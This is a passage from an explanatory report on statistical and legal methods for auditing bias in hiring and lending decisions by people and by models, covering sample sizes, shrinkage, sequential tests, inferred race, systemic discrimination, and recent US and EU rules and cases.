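At the bank with the biased model, the underwriter would have approved equal numbers from each group but followed the model's advice instead. At the second bank, the biased underwriter initially refused ten more people from group 2 and ignored the model's advice to approve them. At the third bank, the underwriter treated the groups equally until the model recommended approving ten more people from each, and she accepted that advice only for group 1. Kentucky's statewide figures resemble the pattern at the third bank.

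The last two banks have identical records of advice, overrides and final decisions, and differ only in the first views. The biased underwriter's bank might stop letting her make some decisions. The bank with selective overrides could set common rules for when an underwriter may reject a recommendation.

Unequal override rates don't prove unfairness. If more of group 2's recommended applicants barely reached the model's cutoff, a fair underwriter might overrule more of those recommendations, so the auditor should compare applicants with similar scores. The underwriter may also have had a good reason to overrule the model, such as a forged payslip. Written reasons help only if the auditor checks whether she applied the same reason to similar applicants in both groups. If she approved applicants the model would have rejected, the auditor can check whether they repaid equally often in both groups.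 The auditor can't do this for recommended applicants she rejected, because of the selective labels problem: nobody observes whether they would have repaid.

Asking people for a first view takes time and can change their final decision, since they may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to. A bank could ask for first views in a random sample of cases and check whether the final decisions differ from those in the other cases.

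Giving advice at random avoids the need for first views. The bank withholds the model's advice in a randomly chosen set of cases, and the auditor measures how much the gap changes:

effect of advice on the gap = gap with advice − gap without advice

At the three invented banks, this effect would be 10 points, zero and 10 points. The records of advice would then show whether a 10-point effect came from a biased model or from selective overrides. With 1,000 applicants from each group assessed with advice and another 1,000 from each assessed without it, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. Where the law permits, the bank could also randomly vary whether the advice is group-blind, to test whether its underwriters behave like the one in the model by Gillis and colleagues. It should repeat the experiment after a major upgrade, because of the effect Khan describes.

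Underwriters may learn from the model's advice and apply what they learned to cases where they don't receive it, which would make the measured effect of the advice too small. Assigning whole offices to work with or without the model reduces this problem but requires many offices.

If the bank can't withhold advice, the auditor can compare applicants just above and below the score at which the recommendation changes. But other things may change at the same score. At Kentucky's threshold, the risk label also changed from moderate to high, and more defendants had a prior felony conviction. Albright therefore measured the jump in lenient bail at that score before and after the law. It was 6.5 points before and 12.7 after, so at most 6.2 points came from the recommendation. To use this method, a bank has to keep its records from before it introduced the advice.

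## How do small samples, missing group data and biased records distort an audit?

A bank that withholds a model's advice at random needs thousands of applicants to measure a change of a few percentage points. Ordinary audits also need large samples to measure differences that small, which is a bigger problem when the decision-maker is a person.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a recruiter invites 50% of group 1's applicants to interview and 45% of group 2's. In a small sample, chance could hide that gap, or make a fair recruiter appear to have one. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, adapt a standard formula to this problem. With equal numbers from each group, the auditor needs this many cases per group:

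n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) / gap²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of accusing a fair recruiter at 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power, which is the chance of catching an unfair one, at 80%. For selection rates, v is p × (1 − p), where p is the group's rate:

n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many cases. Testing for separation also takes more cases than comparing selection rates, because each rate it compares covers only some of the applicants. An audit needs about 1,090 applicants per group to tell selection rates of 80% and 75% apart. If those figures are instead approval rates among applicants who would repay, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, it needs about 2,310 per group. In an income-prediction model that Singh and colleagues examined, testing for separation took about 1.6 times as many cases as testing for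 statistical parity.

An auditor can run a model on 1,560 files from each group, but a recruiter may never decide that many. The auditor also cannot choose the mix of a recruiter's past cases. If only a tenth of the recruiter's applicants come from group 2, the auditor needs about 8,640 decisions in total instead of 3,120.

With 300 applicants from each group, the auditor has only a 23% chance of detecting the 5-point gap. A measured gap must reach about 8 points to be statistically significant, so an auditor who did detect this recruiter's bias would overstate it.

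No significant gap in 300 cases per group is therefore weak evidence of fairness. Singh and colleagues suggest that an internal auditor who wants to show that a system is fair might reverse the test, presuming that the gap is larger than tolerable until the data indicate otherwise. They add that the tolerable level could be the unfairness that existed before the model. For a bank, that would be the gap in its underwriters' decisions, and the estimate of that gap is also uncertain.

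### Pooling and shrinkage

Together, ten recruiters who have each seen 160 applicants per group provide enough cases to detect an average gap of 5 points. But biases in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2024) graded by name 97 of the companies from their earlier experiment with fictitious applicants. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but the companies' gaps by sex varied nearly three times as much as their gaps by race, even after the researchers removed the variation due to chance.

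To judge individuals, an auditor can combine each person's own record with everyone else's. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls noisy estimates towards the average:

adjusted gap = average gap + V / (V + s²) × (measured gap − average gap)

V is the variance of the true gaps across people, and s is the standard error of one person's measured gap. Suppose the average gap is 5 points and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 3. One recruiter has a measured gap of 12 points with a standard error of 6, so her adjusted gap is 6.4. Another has a measured gap of 10 points with a standard error of 2, so her adjusted gap is 8.5. The second recruiter is probably more biased, although her measured gap is smaller.

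The same reversal occurred at the top of the report card, which measures gaps in proportional terms (as differences in logarithms).

| | AutoNation | Genuine Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Contact rate, white names | 14% | 33% |
| Contact rate, Black names | 9% | 24% |
| Measured gap | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Standard error | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Adjusted gap | 0.23 | 0.25 |

In Kline and colleagues' study, the formula above ranked companies less accurately than the unadjusted gaps did, because companies with precise estimates tended to discriminate less. The researchers therefore used a more elaborate method that pulled each company's estimate towards those of companies with similar standard errors.

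In one version of their grading, Kline and colleagues also used each company's industry. Disney had contacted Black applicants slightly more often than white ones, but the estimate had a large standard error. Most of its sampled jobs were in shops, and similar retailers had large gaps, so Disney received the worst of four grades. They acknowledge that this adjustment improves accuracy on average but can mislead about companies that are unusual for their industry. The adjustment is statistical discrimination applied to employers, because it judges each company partly by its industry. If an audit graded underwriters the same way, one with a short record could fairly object to being judged mainly on her colleagues' decisions.

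Even adjusted gaps don't support a full ranking. Giving every company its own rank would put an expected 27% of pairs in the wrong order. The researchers therefore weighted a wrong ordering four times as heavily as a right one, so they separated two companies only when they were at least 80% sure of the order. Without industry data, this produced three grades, with two companies in the worst, 14 in the best and 81 in between. The average gap was 24% in the worst grade and 3% in the best.

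The expected share of misordered pairs fell to 3.9%, but most pairs are now ties. Among pairs with different grades, about one in seven is still likely to be in the wrong order.

### Many tests, many false alarms

Suppose a bank tests 100 underwriters for bias at the 5% significance level, and 20 of them are biased. With 80% power, it would catch 16 of the 20 and wrongly flag four of the 80 fair ones, so a fifth of those flagged would be fair. With 23% power, it would catch about five and still wrongly flag four, so nearly half of those flagged would be fair.

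The bank could divide the 5% by the number of tests and flag only underwriters with a p-value below 0.0005. It would rarely accuse anyone falsely, but it would miss most of the biased underwriters. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of accusations that are wrong. In a common version, the auditor lists the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no more than 0.05 × its position / 100, and flags everyone up to and including that one.

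In a 2021 version of their original paper, Kline and colleagues held the false discovery rate to 5% and identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, so about one of the 23 is likely to be a mistake. The report card gave only two companies its worst grade because it compares companies with each other, and showing that a company is worse than others is harder than showing that it discriminates at all.

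Dividing applicants into more groups leaves fewer people in each and requires more tests. Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, so 10,000 applicants would leave an average of 250 in each. Comparing one reference subgroup with each of the others takes 39 tests, which at the 5% significance level would produce about two false alarms if the decisions were fair. Comparing every possible pair takes 780 tests and would produce about 39 false alarms.

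### Checking as the cases come in

Repeated checks on the same person cause false alarms too. If an auditor tests a fair underwriter ten times at equal intervals as her cases accumulate, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%. Testing only once, after a fixed number of cases, avoids this, but an unfair underwriter would keep refusing people unfairly in the meantime.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an auditor can check after every case. She starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the decisions are unfair. Each round uses one randomly drawn applicant from each group:

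new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (D₁ − D₂)]

D₁ and D₂ are the two decisions, and λ is a stake between −1 and 1 that she sets before seeing them. If the underwriter approves both groups equally often, every round is a fair bet, and the chance that her wealth ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore stop and report unfairness as soon as her wealth reaches $20.

The underwriter in an earlier example approves 80% of group 1's applicants and 70% of otherwise identical applicants from group 2. With a stake of 0.26, the auditor's wealth grows by 26% whenever only group 1's applicant is approved and shrinks by 26% whenever only group 2's is. She would typically reach $20 after about 225 pairs. That is the best stake for this underwriter, but the auditor wouldn't know that in advance. Chugg and colleagues start the stake at zero and adjust it as results come in, so detection usually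 takes longer.

An extended version of the test covers cases where the model or the applicants change during the audit, so it also suits audits of people, whose habits drift. Testing many people at once still makes false accusations more likely. An auditor watching 100 underwriters would have to raise the threshold to $2,000 to keep the overall chance of a false accusation at 5%.

### When nobody recorded the group

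All of these tests require the auditor to know which group each person belongs to. US mortgage lenders report applicants' race, but the law generally bars lenders from asking about it for car loans or credit cards. Auditors often infer race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname and on where each racial group lives.

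Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group 1 and 40% to group 2. Her neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 of group 1's members and six in 10,000 of group 2's. The auditor multiplies the two figures for each group, which gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The chance that she belongs to group 2 is then 2.4 / (0.6 + 2.4), or 80%. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. That assumption fails if, for example, immigrants from one country share both surnames and neighbourhoods.

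Suppose a lender approves 60% of group 1's 1,000 applicants and 40% of group 2's 1,000, and the auditor mistakenly assigns 200 people from each group to the other. The effect on the measured gap in approval rates depends on who those people are.

| | True groups | Errors unrelated to approval | Errors related to neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group 1 | 60% | 56% | 64% |
| Approval rate, group 2 | 40% | 44% | 36% |
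| Gap | 20 points | 12 points | 28 points |

In the middle column, each inferred group mixes members of the two real ones, so the gap shrinks and the auditor would need nearly three times as many cases to detect it. In the last column, the lender approves 60% of the group 2 members whom the auditor mistakes for group 1, perhaps because they live in richer areas, but only 35% of the rest. In group 1, it approves 40% of the misclassified people and 65% of the others. These errors exaggerate the gap.

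An auditor can avoid assigning each person to a single group by counting someone with an 80% chance of being in group 2 as four-fifths of a member. But this method can miss disparate treatment entirely. For example, 100 applicants might have names and addresses that give each of them an even chance of belonging to either group. If the lender approves 30 of the 50 who are really in group 1 and 20 of the 50 in group 2, the auditor credits each group with 25 approvals and finds no gap.

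A better remedy is to ask a random sample of applicants for their group, where the law permits, and measure the errors separately among those approved and those refused. Even correct answers may not match what the decision-maker saw. An interviewer responds to the race she perceives, while a model given only the file can use only the clues in it.

### When the measure of success is biased

Employers often judge success by supervisors' ratings. Suppose a screener holds group 2 to a tougher standard, and as a result 84 of every 100 people hired from group 2 do the job well, compared with 70 from group 1. If supervisors recognise all the good workers from group 1 but only five-sixths of those from group 2, the auditor counts 70 good ratings per 100 hires in each group, and an outcome test doesn't detect the tougher standard.

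Biased ratings may distort a test for separation more or less, depending on which workers the supervisors underrate. In a hypothetical example, a company gives 1,000 applicants from each group a month's trial regardless of the screener's decision, so no outcomes are missing. Half of each group work well. Supervisors rate group 1 accurately but underrate 125 of the 500 good workers in group 2.

| Share the screener passed | Good workers | Poor workers |
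|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% (400 of 500) | 20% (100 of 500) |
| Group 2, true performance | 60% (300 of 500) | 25% (125 of 500) |
| Group 2, ratings with errors unrelated to the screener's | 60% (225 of 375) | 32% (200 of 625) |
| Group 2, ratings with the same prejudice as the screener's | 80% (300 of 375) | 20% (125 of 625) |

If the supervisors' errors are unrelated to the screener's, the auditor still finds that the screener passed only 60% of group 2's good workers. In the last row, the supervisors and the screener both mark people down for the same accent, so all 125 underrated workers are people the screener rejected, and the unfair screener satisfies separation exactly.

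To catch this, the auditor needs a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the supervisors' opinions, such as how many mistakes each worker made.

### Equal treatment of unequal records

Even an accurate record can reflect earlier discrimination. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, divide a gap between groups into two parts. Direct discrimination, which corresponds to disparate treatment, is the part a decision-maker causes herself. Systemic discrimination is the part she passes on because discrimination elsewhere has given equally qualified people different records.

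Suppose two groups are equally able, but earlier employers favoured group 1, so 60% of its applicants have work experience compared with 40% of group 2's. A recruiter invites 50% of experienced applicants and 20% of the others, regardless of group. She therefore invites 38% of group 1 and 32% of group 2. She would pass a paired-application test, but the 6-point gap is entirely systemic.

A second recruiter treats group 1 the same way, but invites only 45% of experienced applicants and 10% of the others from group 2. Her overall rate for group 2 is 24%, so the total gap is 14 points:

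total gap = direct part + systemic part

To isolate the direct part, the auditor can apply both of the recruiter's standards to group 1's records. The direct part is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points, which leaves 7 points as systemic. If the auditor uses group 2's records instead, the direct part is 8 points and the systemic part is 6. Bohren and colleagues suggest averaging the two results as one option.

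The auditor also has to choose which stage of the process to start from. In one example, a doctor recommends cancer screening slightly more often for Black patients than for white patients with the same notes. But the nurse who writes the notes describes the same medical history as more serious when the patient is white. An auditor who starts from the notes will conclude that the doctor favours Black patients, while one who starts from what patients told the nurse will conclude that the clinic favours white patients.

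To measure systemic discrimination in hiring, researchers sent about 1,000 fictitious applications to companies in the car industry, which had the largest racial gap in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. Among applicants with no experience, 25.6% of those with white names got a callback, compared with 13.2% of those with Black names. With one previous job on the résumé, the figures were 31% and 27%. An auditor who tested only experienced applicants would find a 4-point gap and miss that Black applicants had a harder time getting that experience.

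Bohren and colleagues then estimated how the first round of hiring affects the second. They counted local vacancies and asked 107 hiring managers how often a callback leads to a job offer. In a town with eight vacancies, the median, total discrimination in the second round was nearly twice its direct part. This estimate relies on the managers' recollections. The evidence that experience narrows the racial gap is also only suggestive, because after adjusting for city the reduction was 8.3 points with a standard error of 4.4.

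In another experiment, the researchers had a language model write recommendation letters from identical résumés under men's and women's names. They then asked 296 hiring managers to assess the candidates. The managers rated a candidate with a woman's name about the same as a man if her letter had been written for a man, but about 0.27 standard deviations lower if it had been written for a woman. An auditor who swapped only the names on finished applications would have found almost no discrimination.

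People who are told that a record is biased may still not fully correct for it. In an earlier version of the paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) randomly assigned workers to two groups and gave recommenders performance scores that were too high for one group and too low for the other. Evaluators then judged the workers from the recommenders' assessments. Both recommenders and evaluators knew about the bias and were paid for accuracy. The recommenders corrected for only part of the bias, and the evaluators made no significant further correction. A developer who knows the size of such a bias can subtract it from a model's inputs, as Arnold and colleagues did with defendants' criminal records.

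## What does the law ask an audit of hiring or lending to show?

A recruiter who treats every applicant alike can still pass on a gap that earlier employers created, because one group arrives with less experience. She has not broken the law if it prohibits only disparate treatment, but if it also prohibits disparate impact, her employer may have to justify asking for experience. US employment law covers both, though federal agencies spent much of 2026 trying to narrow or abandon disparate impact.

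### The four-fifths ratio

The lender in the first example approved 560 of group 1's 1,000 applicants and 440 of group 2's. The four-fifths ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one:

44% / 56% = 0.79

A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, so an employer with these figures would narrowly fail.

*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, by Raghavan and Kim, traces the four-fifths threshold to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978 to settle their differences over pre-employment tests. An employer didn't have to prove that a test predicted job performance if the test had no adverse impact. Such proof was expensive, so employers had a strong reason to stay above 0.8. The agencies called the ratio a "rule of thumb", and courts have generally refused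 to treat it as the legal test.

A disparate-impact case has three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice screens out one group disproportionately. The four-fifths ratio is relevant only to this step. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer equally well.

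Even there, the four-fifths rule is crude because it ignores sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, one with 100 applicants of each sex and the other with ten. Both have a ratio of 0.67, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would have suggested bias against men. If the smaller firm gave every applicant a 25% chance of being hired, its ratio would still fall below 0.8, in one direction or the other, about 78% of the time. Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the gap. It could even at the larger firm, where a fair process would produce a gap that big about one time in ten.

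The ratio can also miss discrimination. The employers in the 2022 experiment with fictitious applications would pass easily, because their contact rate for Black names was 0.92 times their rate for white names. The mortgage lenders of 2018 and 2019 would also pass. Their approval rates had a ratio of 0.89, even though they refused Black applicants more than twice as often as white applicants.

Raghavan and Kim are more worried about developers who use the ratio as a design target. The lender above could reach exactly 0.80 by approving eight more people from group 2, even if all eight later defaulted. A developer has better options because she can test a model in ways that aren't possible once an employer has used it and the rejected applicants have gone elsewhere.

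### The same duty for recruiters and software

The Guidelines apply to any selection procedure, from a written test to a casual interview, and in 1988 the Supreme Court confirmed that plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims over supervisors' subjective judgements. In principle, then, the same three steps apply to a recruiter's decisions and a résumé model's.

The evidence for models and people differs, though. At the second step, an employer can check whether a model's scores predict performance, at least among the people it hired, but few recruiters record scores to check. At the third step, a plaintiff's expert can retrain a model without a suspect feature and see whether accuracy falls. A model can also serve as the less discriminatory alternative to a person. Li and colleagues' exploration model without demographic inputs might qualify, because it would have selected more Black and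 Hispanic applicants for interviews than the recruiters did. A court would still have to decide how far to trust the model's estimated hiring rate.

US law limits how an employer can fix a gap between groups. Since 1991 it has barred employers from adjusting test scores or setting different cutoffs by race or sex, which rules out the usual way of satisfying separation.

### Do the Guidelines still stand?

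The 1978 guidelines were still in effect in early December 2026, but they may not be for long. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, were unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the office would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap between groups and that their proposed alternative would work equally well. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines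 on unintended discrimination in hiring, a description that fits the 1978 guidelines.

Withdrawal would not end disparate-impact claims, because Congress wrote the three steps into the Civil Rights Act in 1991 and applicants can sue without the agency's help. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends those provisions as one of the few existing checks on automated screening. A selection ratio can't settle what Burrows, a former EEOC chair, describes as the one legal question for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

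Outside auditors may also lose data. In July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the yearly reports in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex, race and job category (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). These reports don't give selection rates, because they count employees rather than applicants, but they could help an auditor decide which employers to examine.

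### Auditing a model built to pass

The company pymetrics sold employers screening models designed to meet the four-fifths ratio. Applicants played twelve short games, and the model compared their play with that of 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers in the same job. Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on more than 10,000 past players who had given their sex and race. It divided the pass rate of the lowest-scoring group by that of the highest, and required a ratio of at least 0.8 at both the 50th and 70th percentile cutoffs. A model can pass at the lower cutoff and fail at the higher one. For example, if 54% of one group and 46% of another clear the lower cutoff, the ratio is 0.85, but if 34% and 26% clear the higher one, the ratio is 0.76.

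*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* reports a 2021 audit of pymetrics by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, who examined the company's source code and data with its cooperation. They found that pymetrics did what it claimed and had reasonable safeguards against mistakes and deliberate tampering. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the outside auditors say these four did not materially write or change the methods or results.

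The audit showed that the company ran its chosen test faithfully, but it did not cover how the models treated real applicants after release. If 10,000 players are split evenly among five racial groups, a measured ratio of 0.80 at the higher cutoff has a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.89. A developer who tries many combinations of games and keeps one that passes will therefore sometimes keep one that passed by chance. A passing ratio also does not show whether the employer picked its "best performers" fairly.

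An employer couldn't run the same check on a recruiter, since she can't assess 10,000 people before her first day, but it could count her decisions afterwards.

### New York City's audit law

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish the selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

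The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, or check whether the tool predicts job performance. The law doesn't require audits of human recruiters. The city also limits the law to tools that replace human judgement or outweigh every other factor, so an employer can argue that it doesn't cover a tool whose score recruiters treat as one consideration among several. But people with the final say may still follow a model closely, as in the experiment with biased advice.

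Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. A bank deciding between recruiters and software would learn little from such a regime, because it rarely produces figures for software and produces none for recruiters.

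### The case against Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. The suit raises the question of whether a software supplier can be liable for its customers' hiring. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleges discrimination on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

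In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The claims concerned disability discrimination and California employment law, according to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. The ruling doesn't establish that Workday's hiring software discriminates, and the court has not yet certified a class.

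That question is still open. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have. On November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject broader classes based on race, sex, age and disability. A hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

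Several of Workday's arguments are about what an audit can prove:

- **Who decided.** Workday says its customers' recruiters chose whom to reject, so a court would have to look at each job separately.
- **Which tool.** Two different companies built the three disputed features, and each employer switches them on and configures them.
- **Missing group data.** The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over do not include it.
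- **No visible effect.** Plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument is weaker than it sounds because people who join such a suit have mostly been turned down everywhere, so their stories will look alike whether or not the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would cover all applicants, including successful ones, and show whether the gap in rejection rates between older and younger people was wider at the 112 employers than at the others. It would also need to adjust for differences between the two sets of employers.

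The first two arguments matter because human discretion has blocked large class actions before. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, largely because local managers had made their own decisions on pay and promotion. Software that scores everyone the same way could be the common practice that was missing in that case. But if each employer sets up the software differently and a recruiter makes the final decision, the case becomes more like Walmart's.

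### Lending after the effects test

Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised an "effects test" for lending much like the one for employment. A neutral lending practice could be illegal if it burdened one group more than another, unless it met a business need that a less harmful practice could not meet as well. The April 2026 rule removed that test, effective July 21.

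The bureau's main reason is the wording of the statute. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws whose text refers to the effects of an action. The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the bureau finds no language about effects in it. The 1977 test rested on congressional committee reports, which the bureau considers insufficient. The bureau also fears that the threat of liability leads lenders to consider race to balance their numbers, and discourages cheaper or more innovative lending.

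The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact in employment. Consumer advocates who commented on the proposal added that the statute makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which implies that some violations are unintended. One federal appeals court has held that the statute covers disparate impact. The rule's supporters answer that no other appeals court has directly decided the question, and that this court too relied mainly on the committee reports.

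No audit can settle what Congress meant in 1974, but the bureau's worry about balancing is partly empirical, and opponents complained that the bureau gave no examples. A regulator would create the pressure to balance that the bureau describes if it demanded equal approval rates for groups that default at different rates. The old test didn't demand that, because a lender could defend a rule that predicted default.

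Two lawsuits seek to overturn the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other, which Rouzer describes, in federal court in Boston. Neither had produced a ruling by early December, and courts don't have to accept the bureau's reading in the meantime. Disparate-impact claims also remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and for other loans in some states. For a car loan or a credit card, the answer may therefore depend on where the borrower lives.

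A separate rule in May reduced the data auditors will be able to see. According to the CFPB, lenders to small businesses no longer have to report prices, reasons for denial, or detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity under its data-collection programme.

### Which audits still matter for disparate treatment?

Under the new official commentary, a neutral criterion is illegal only if it is a proxy that someone designed or applied intending to advantage or disadvantage a group. Some audits are still directly relevant to whether a criterion is such a proxy, while others now provide only background.

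| What the auditor finds | Value as evidence of disparate treatment |
|---|---|
| The answer changes when only the applicant's group changes | Direct |
| A model has a different cutoff for each group | Direct |
| An underwriter accepts an excuse from one group and not the other | Strong, if the cases are otherwise alike |
| Similar files have different denial rates | Circumstantial, and weaker if the underwriter saw facts the auditor didn't |
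| Borderline borrowers from one group repay more often | Circumstantial, since an honest error in a model can do the same |
| Creditworthy applicants from one group get fewer loans | Little on its own |

Only the direct part of the recruiter's 14-point gap would count. Statistical discrimination counts in full even when it is accurate, because a lender who uses race to predict default treats people differently by race.

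The narrower rule is easier to satisfy with a model than with a human decision-maker, because a developer can leave sex and race out of a model, while an underwriter who meets applicants can't avoid learning their sex and often their race. Under a similar rule for courts, an auditor would have more to investigate in the decisions of New York's judges than in those of the race-blind bail algorithm, even though the algorithm's gap is larger.

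Proxies are the exception, and there the auditor needs the developer's records. Suppose a lender adds a feature that barely improves its forecasts of default but sharply improves its ability to guess the applicant's race. The lender should have to explain why it wanted the feature, though adding it doesn't prove intent. The disclosure that Rambachan and colleagues recommend would be useful here.

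Regulation B explicitly treats people and models differently in one respect, their use of age. A statistically validated scoring system may use age to predict repayment, as long as being 62 or older doesn't count against an applicant. A loan officer using her own judgement may consider age only to assess a specific element of creditworthiness, such as how long an applicant's income will last. The loan officer's rule also covers any method that isn't a validated scoring system, so it would seem to apply to a language model that a bank has never tested against its own borrowers' repayments.

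The rule left in place the duty to tell applicants why they were refused, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. An auditor should test those reasons by experiment, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with language models.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes software that screens job applicants or scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its developer will have to manage the risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer or lender will have to assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A lender will also have to assess a credit-scoring system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Act sets no equivalent of the four-fifths ratio, so a developer will still have to choose a fairness criterion and defend it.

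These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The older EU equality directives apply to decisions made by people and by software. They prohibit direct discrimination. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. In employment, the directives cover race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. In credit, the EU-wide rules cover only race and sex, though many countries go further. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer or lender has to prove there was none.

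Those facts are easier to get when software was involved in the decision. The AI Act allows developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, and it will entitle people to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Neither provision applies to purely human decisions. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Galina Meister, a qualified engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview, had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else. The court added that a national court could count the company's refusal to tell her anything as evidence of discrimination.
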